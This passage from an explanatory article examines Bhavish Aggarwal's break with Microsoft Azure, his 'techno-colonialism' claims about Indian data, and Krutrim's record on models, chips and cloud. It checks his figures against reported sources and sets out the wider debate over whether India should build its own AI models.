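The critics objected mainly to the word "illness". Ayden, a non-binary copywriter, feared for the safety of LGBTQI+ employees at Ola, which had put up a Pride Month post the year before. Tanuj Kumar Kukreti, a product manager, was milder. He thought Aggarwal was entitled to be angry if software got his own pronouns wrong, but said that "they" was standard for an unknown gender and that people outside the two usual genders had appeared in Indian literature for thousands of years. The News Minute read the comment about CVs as close to a threat to queer people's job prospects. Aggarwal had not said he would reject such applicants, but the concern was understandable. In his defence he cited Ola's scooter factory, which he said employed almost 5,000 women and no men on its production lines. That is a substantial commitment to hiring women, but it does not address the concerns about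 how Ola would treat transgender staff.

Avashia and Farhana M worked for multinationals, which may have confirmed the suspicions of Aggarwal's supporters. But Ayden and Kukreti worked for Indian firms, and nearly all the critics were Indians arguing about India. The News Minute also argued that Aggarwal had himself borrowed his complaint from Western conservatives. That seems fair, at least about his vocabulary, since "woke" and "DEI", the corporate diversity programmes he promised to fight, are both American terms.

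### Did Ola leave Azure?

On 22 May, eleven days after his announcement, Aggarwal wrote: "Done. As committed, Azure spend is now 0." He said all of Ola's workloads were on Krutrim's cloud. Data Center Dynamics reported the exit as fact. The public evidence for it is essentially his word, though nothing contradicts the claim about Azure.

The claim about "all workloads" was wrong. About a week later, the Economic Times reported that Ola was still moving systems off Amazon's cloud, AWS. Aggarwal estimated, according to Inc42's *Ola Cloud Migration*, that Microsoft was losing ₹5–25 lakh a day (a lakh is 100,000) and that Amazon would lose ₹30–40 lakh. Ola had therefore been spending more with Amazon than with Microsoft, as sceptics on X had said from the start. Together, the two sums come to less than 1% of what Amazon and Microsoft earned from cloud services in India.

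Two years later the larger move was still unfinished. Sil reported in May 2026 that Krutrim was running Ola Electric's systems but that Ola Consumer, the ride-hailing business, was only "expected to migrate". An undated page on Krutrim's website, *India's AI-First Cloud Platform*, advertises an Ola Group migration involving thousands of virtual machines (computers simulated in software) and petabytes of data, so the company did move a good deal.

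The speed of the Azure exit made some people suspicious. Krutrim had opened its cloud to outside customers only a week before the announcement, according to Inc42's *Bhavish Aggarwal Vs LinkedIn*. One user quoted in Analytics India Magazine's *Ola Has Nothing to Do with Microsoft Azure Anymore* asked why it sounded like a marketing campaign planned in advance, since nobody could make such a move overnight. Either Ola had little on Azure or its engineers had started preparing before the quarrel. Aggarwal's anger could still have been real in either case, but he quickly found a commercial use for it.

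Aggarwal offered a year of free service to any developer who left Azure, "as long as you don't go back to Azure after that", an odd condition from someone protesting against monopolies. He said more than 2,500 developers had signed up, though Business Standard's *Ola moves tech workloads out of Microsoft's Azure, says Bhavish Aggarwal* (2024) said it was unclear whether any companies had. Ola's own companies still provided almost 90% of Krutrim's revenue in the financial year to March 2025, so few of those developers can have become large customers by then.

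## What did he mean by "techno-colonialism", and has India's dependence changed?

Aggarwal used the term "techno-colonialism" in his ANI interview of July 2024, about six weeks after Ola left Azure. He said India produces 20% of the world's data but stores only a tenth of that data itself. The rest goes to data centres abroad, mostly owned by big technology companies. These companies, he said, turn the data into AI and sell it back "to us in dollars". He compared this to the East India Company, the British trading company that ruled much of India until 1858. Under the Company, he said, India exported cotton and imported cloth. "Now we're exporting data and bringing intelligence from abroad," he added, in the part of the interview published in ThePrint's *Ola founder coins term ‘techno-colonialism’*.

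He also thought India earned too little from computing. According to India Tribune, he valued the global industry at about $20 trillion and India's IT services companies at $300 billion, and called that a 2% share. Those figures actually give 1.5%. He objected both to where the data goes and to who makes money from it, and bringing the data back to India would not necessarily change who profits.

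ANI credited him with coining the term, although he told his interviewer he didn't know whether it was a word. Mirca Madianou, a media scholar in London, had already used "technocolonialism" in a 2019 paper about how aid agencies collect refugees' data. Indian businessmen had also been making the comparison with colonialism for years. *Data as a national asset*, by the sociologist Kushang Mishra, quotes Mukesh Ambani, chairman of the conglomerate Reliance, as saying in 2018 that "data colonisation is as bad as the older colonisation". The retailer Future Group, during a legal fight with Amazon, called it the East India Company of the 21st century.

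### Where do the figures come from?

Aggarwal seems to have based the 20% largely on population. He told ANI that Indians are 20% of the world's people, which is slightly too high, and should produce even more than 20% of the world's data because they are young. But someone with a laptop, a modern car and security cameras at home produces far more data than someone with a basic phone.

Santhosh Viswanathan of Intel had already used the figure two months earlier, according to Das (2024) in *India generates 20% of the world’s data*. The Indian government's annual Economic Survey has since repeated it, taking it from a report by the software industry's trade body, Nasscom, according to Kannan in *Economic Survey 2025-26*. Deloitte's *Attracting AI Data Centre Infrastructure Investment in India* says India is "hosting" nearly 20% of the world's data, which is almost the opposite of Aggarwal's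 complaint. It is not clear who measured the 20%, or how. The method matters because streaming a cricket match, for example, uses a lot of data but creates very little.

The claim that 90% is stored abroad is even shakier. Viswanathan said that India had 20% of the data and 2% of the data centres, and Aggarwal may have got his one-tenth by dividing the second figure by the first. But that doesn't really show how much data is stored in India, because the industry measures data centres by their electrical power, much of which goes to computing rather than storage. Telecomlive's *Beyond tax holidays* gives a similar estimate, 90–95% stored or processed overseas, without a source.

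Even India's share of the world's data centres is uncertain. Sen (2025), in *Building India's Data Centres*, put it at about 1% of global capacity, while KPMG's *India data centre opportunity* (2026) put it at 2–3%. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Generates 20% of Global Data* reports the Economic Survey's figure as "about 3%", or roughly 150 data centres out of more than 11,000, though 150 out of 11,000 is 1.4%. On all of these estimates, India has far less capacity than its population would suggest, which supports Aggarwal's broader point.

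His figures are also hard to reconcile with his complaint that most Indian data is not online. If that is true, most of it cannot be going into ChatGPT. Indian languages also make up a tiny share of Common Crawl, which suggests that little of the 20% is the kind of text that language models are trained on.

India had about 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in mid-2025, and the Economic Survey projects about 8 by 2030. KPMG expects India's share of the global market to reach about 5% by then. Knight Frank's *India Data Centre Market Update* credits part of the demand to a data-protection law that took effect in November 2025 and is "compelling" global firms to move their databases to India. "Compelling" seems too strong. Mishra recounts that the government dropped an earlier plan to keep sensitive data in the country, and that the 2023 bill let data leave unless the government restricted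 transfers to a particular country.

The 2026 budget also gave a tax holiday to foreign cloud companies that use Indian data centres. This should keep more data in India, but Amazon, Microsoft and Google may well be the ones renting out the computers.

### Is data like cotton?

Cotton shipped to Lancashire was no longer available to spinners in Bengal, but data can be copied, so Krutrim can still train on a Hindi news article that OpenAI has used. India also matters less as a supplier of data than the comparison with cotton implies. If every Indian website had blocked OpenAI, ChatGPT would probably be worse at Hindi but about as good at everything else.

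The comparison works better for data that only one company holds. Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of Sarvam, made this version of the argument at the Bengaluru Tech Summit in November 2026. He said that when Indians ask a foreign chatbot questions, the data leaves the country and helps train the model, which improves and attracts more users. An Indian competitor cannot download those conversations. Raghavan also used the cotton comparison in nearly the same words as Aggarwal and warned that India could become a "digital colony", according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026).

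Neither man said much about force. The East India Company had an army and collected taxes, while Indians use ChatGPT because they find it useful, and most of them pay nothing. OpenAI, which used to sell only in dollars, introduced rupee prices in August 2025, and that November it began giving Indians a free year of its cheapest paid plan. Aggarwal could reasonably reply that this resembles the "capital dumping" he complained about in 2016, and that Indians will have to pay later.

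His remedy, he told ANI, was for data to belong to the people who create it, and for India to encourage them to share it openly while protecting their privacy. But if Indian data is open to everyone, OpenAI can use it too. He suggested that technology companies make deals with Indian publishers, as they had elsewhere, but said these were "technology battles" rather than legal ones. ANI, which had its own grievance about a story reused abroad, sued OpenAI for copyright infringement that November.

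Mishra's 2024 paper makes a deeper objection, which is about the Indian state and Indian business in general rather than Aggarwal in particular. It argues that they treat data as a national resource, which a draft government policy of 2019 likened to a coal mine, and object only when foreigners extract it. Indian companies can then collect people's data in much the same way as foreign ones, with the same business models, and call this decolonisation. His main example is Reliance. Less than two years after Ambani's speech about data colonisation, Meta bought about 10% of Reliance's digital business, and the two companies linked Reliance's online grocery service to WhatsApp.

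Some of this applies to Aggarwal. He went further than many businessmen by saying that creators should own their data, but he wanted the data mainly as material for "the largest intelligence possible", which a company he owned hoped to build. A farmer whose voice recordings train a model gains little from the company being Indian unless she also gets a say or some money. Aggarwal did not propose anything like the Māori ideas of data sovereignty that Mishra points to, under which the community acts as guardian of its data and no single body can own it.

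### "Totally hopeless"

When Aggarwal taunted Altman, he left out the question Altman had been answering. At an event in Delhi in June 2023, the investor Rajan Anandan asked Altman how a small Indian team with perhaps $10 million could build something substantial. Altman replied that it was "totally hopeless" to compete with OpenAI at training foundation models, but that they should try anyway. He later said people had taken the remark out of context.

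Aggarwal called it "genuinely wrong" and admitted it had hurt his ego. He said California's technology leaders suffered from a "white man burden", the colonial idea that Europeans had a duty to civilize everyone else. He also conceded California was very productive.

Krutrim had far more than $10 million and did not come close to OpenAI, so its record does not refute Altman. Models from the Chinese company DeepSeek did rival OpenAI's in early 2025, and Krutrim soon offered them on its own cloud.

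### What happened to the full stack?

Aggarwal told ANI that Krutrim would build the "full stack", meaning models, cloud and chips. He said it would have a frontier model, one in the class of ChatGPT, "in about a year or so", but described the whole plan as a 10–20 year vision.

That deadline passed in mid-2025 without a frontier model. In February 2025 Aggarwal had launched a research arm, Krutrim AI Lab, and released several open-weight models. The main one, Krutrim-2, used a Mistral model's architecture and had 12 billion parameters, which was small for the time. Outlook Business reported that Krutrim's models were getting about a thousand downloads a month, compared with millions for popular ones.

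He also announced an investment of ₹2,000 crore, with ₹10,000 crore (over $1 billion) to follow. In June Aggarwal said more than ₹2,000 crore had been invested and the total could reach ₹10,000 crore by the next year (Palak Agarwal, 2025, *Bhavish Aggarwal on Kruti launch*). The larger sum had still not arrived when Outlook Business reviewed the company about six months later. By then he had pledged some of his Ola Electric shares to borrow money for Krutrim. In May 2026 the company said it had no immediate need for outside funding, "including from its founder".

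The June 2025 event was the launch of Kruti, an assistant meant to book cabs, order food and make payments. It relied partly on other companies' open models, which was sensible for an assistant but odd for a company set up to make its own models. A former executive told Outlook Business that Krutrim was organized to train models, whereas a product of this general kind mostly needs engineers who can integrate existing ones. By mid-December Kruti had a little over 100,000 downloads on Google's app store. ChatGPT had more than 110 million users in India.

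In September 2025 Krutrim laid off about 50 people in its linguistics division, including some who worked on regional-language models, according to HRKatha's *Krutrim reportedly cuts 20–25 jobs in second round of layoffs* (2026). It needed such people to build an AI rooted in Indian languages. Kruti disappeared from the app stores and the web in April 2026, according to Outlook Business' *Bhavish Aggarwal’s AI Bet Hits Another Snag as Kruti Goes Offline*.

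Krutrim did not deliver its chips either. Aggarwal announced a family of chips on 15 August 2024, India's Independence Day, starting with an AI chip called Bodhi 1, due in 2026. The schedule slipped after much of the team quit, and Krutrim paused chip design in late 2025. Aggarwal had never planned to manufacture the chips himself. He told ANI that Tata and others would build the factories India needed, and that the country should make use of Taiwan's industry. So even a finished Krutrim chip might well have been made in Taiwan.

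He did build the cloud. It made its first annual profit, with a margin of more than 10%, according to the company statement in Daily Excelsior's *Krutrim announces strategic pivot to AI cloud services*. Krutrim also said it had more than 25 large business customers, and that customers outside Ola had committed to most of its GPU capacity (GPUs are the chips that do most AI computing). This would be a big change from the previous year, when it depended on Ola's companies. But Krutrim did not say how much of the ₹300 crore came from customers outside Ola.

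The statement also describes a "full-stack cloud service" that runs "without external dependencies". In 2024 Aggarwal's full stack had included frontier models and chips, but the term now covered only the cloud. That cloud still depends on foreign hardware. Whalesbook's *Krutrim Shifts to AI Cloud, Reports First Profit Amid Ola Funding* identifies Krutrim's flagship system as Nvidia's GB200. Nvidia designs its chips in California and has most of them made in Taiwan.

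The American government can also decide who may buy them. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on exports of advanced AI chips to most countries, including India. The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May, just before companies had to comply.

### "Renting it locally"

In April 2025 Aggarwal announced that Krutrim was among the first companies in the world to host Meta's Llama 4 models on Indian servers, at a price of ₹7–17 per million tokens. He called this a way to keep India's "digital sovereignty intact".

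Aaditya Aanand, who was building an AI start-up, dismissed the entire offering as "just a repackaging" in a post quoted in Business Today's *'Entire offering is just a repackaging'* (2025). "You are not building India's future, you are just renting it locally," he wrote. He said that Google's and OpenAI's small models cost less than ₹10, and that an intern with a good PC could host an open model in a bedroom.

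Aanand was right that hosting Llama 4 is not much of a technical achievement, though the larger version needs much more than a bedroom PC. Any values the model has are still Meta's. But local hosting addresses part of Aggarwal's complaint. Questions can stay on servers in India, an Indian company earns the fee, and Meta cannot easily take the model back once Krutrim has downloaded it.

That last advantage looked more important in June 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, to withdraw its two most advanced models. They came back on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Indian businesses had no say in the decision. It illustrates dependence better than anything in Aggarwal's interview, but he does not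 appear to have commented on it.

The models were gone for less than three weeks, and customers could use others in the meantime. But a hospital or a bank might still hesitate to build an important service on a model that a foreign government can switch off. Keeping a copy of an open model in India would have helped, even if that model was less capable. It would not guarantee access to the next model, or to the chips needed to run it.

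### Build models or use them?

Nandan Nilekani, who co-founded the software company Infosys and led the creation of Aadhaar, has argued that India should concentrate on applications of AI. At a Meta event in Bengaluru in October 2024, he said that India should leave building large models to the American companies spending billions on them, and use those models to help build small ones for Indian needs. More recently, he has promoted voice as the way to bring AI to people who cannot easily type. Krutrim's record supports his argument on cost. But his plan assumes that large models will remain available at a reasonable price, which became a little less certain in June 2026.

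Raghavan also worked on Aadhaar, but he wants India to build its own models. In Business Today's *Sarvam's Vivek Raghavan on why sovereign AI is no longer optional* (2026), he called for investment in Indian models, computing and talent. He did so days after Anthropic withdrew its models, and after Sarvam had raised $300 million. Sarvam has gone further than Krutrim in developing models. It released one with 105 billion parameters in 2026 and plans another with a trillion.

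Like Aggarwal, Raghavan has something to sell. On the day of his speech about cotton, his company Sarvam opened Token Factory, a service that offers developers Sarvam's models and foreign ones, running on GPUs in India.
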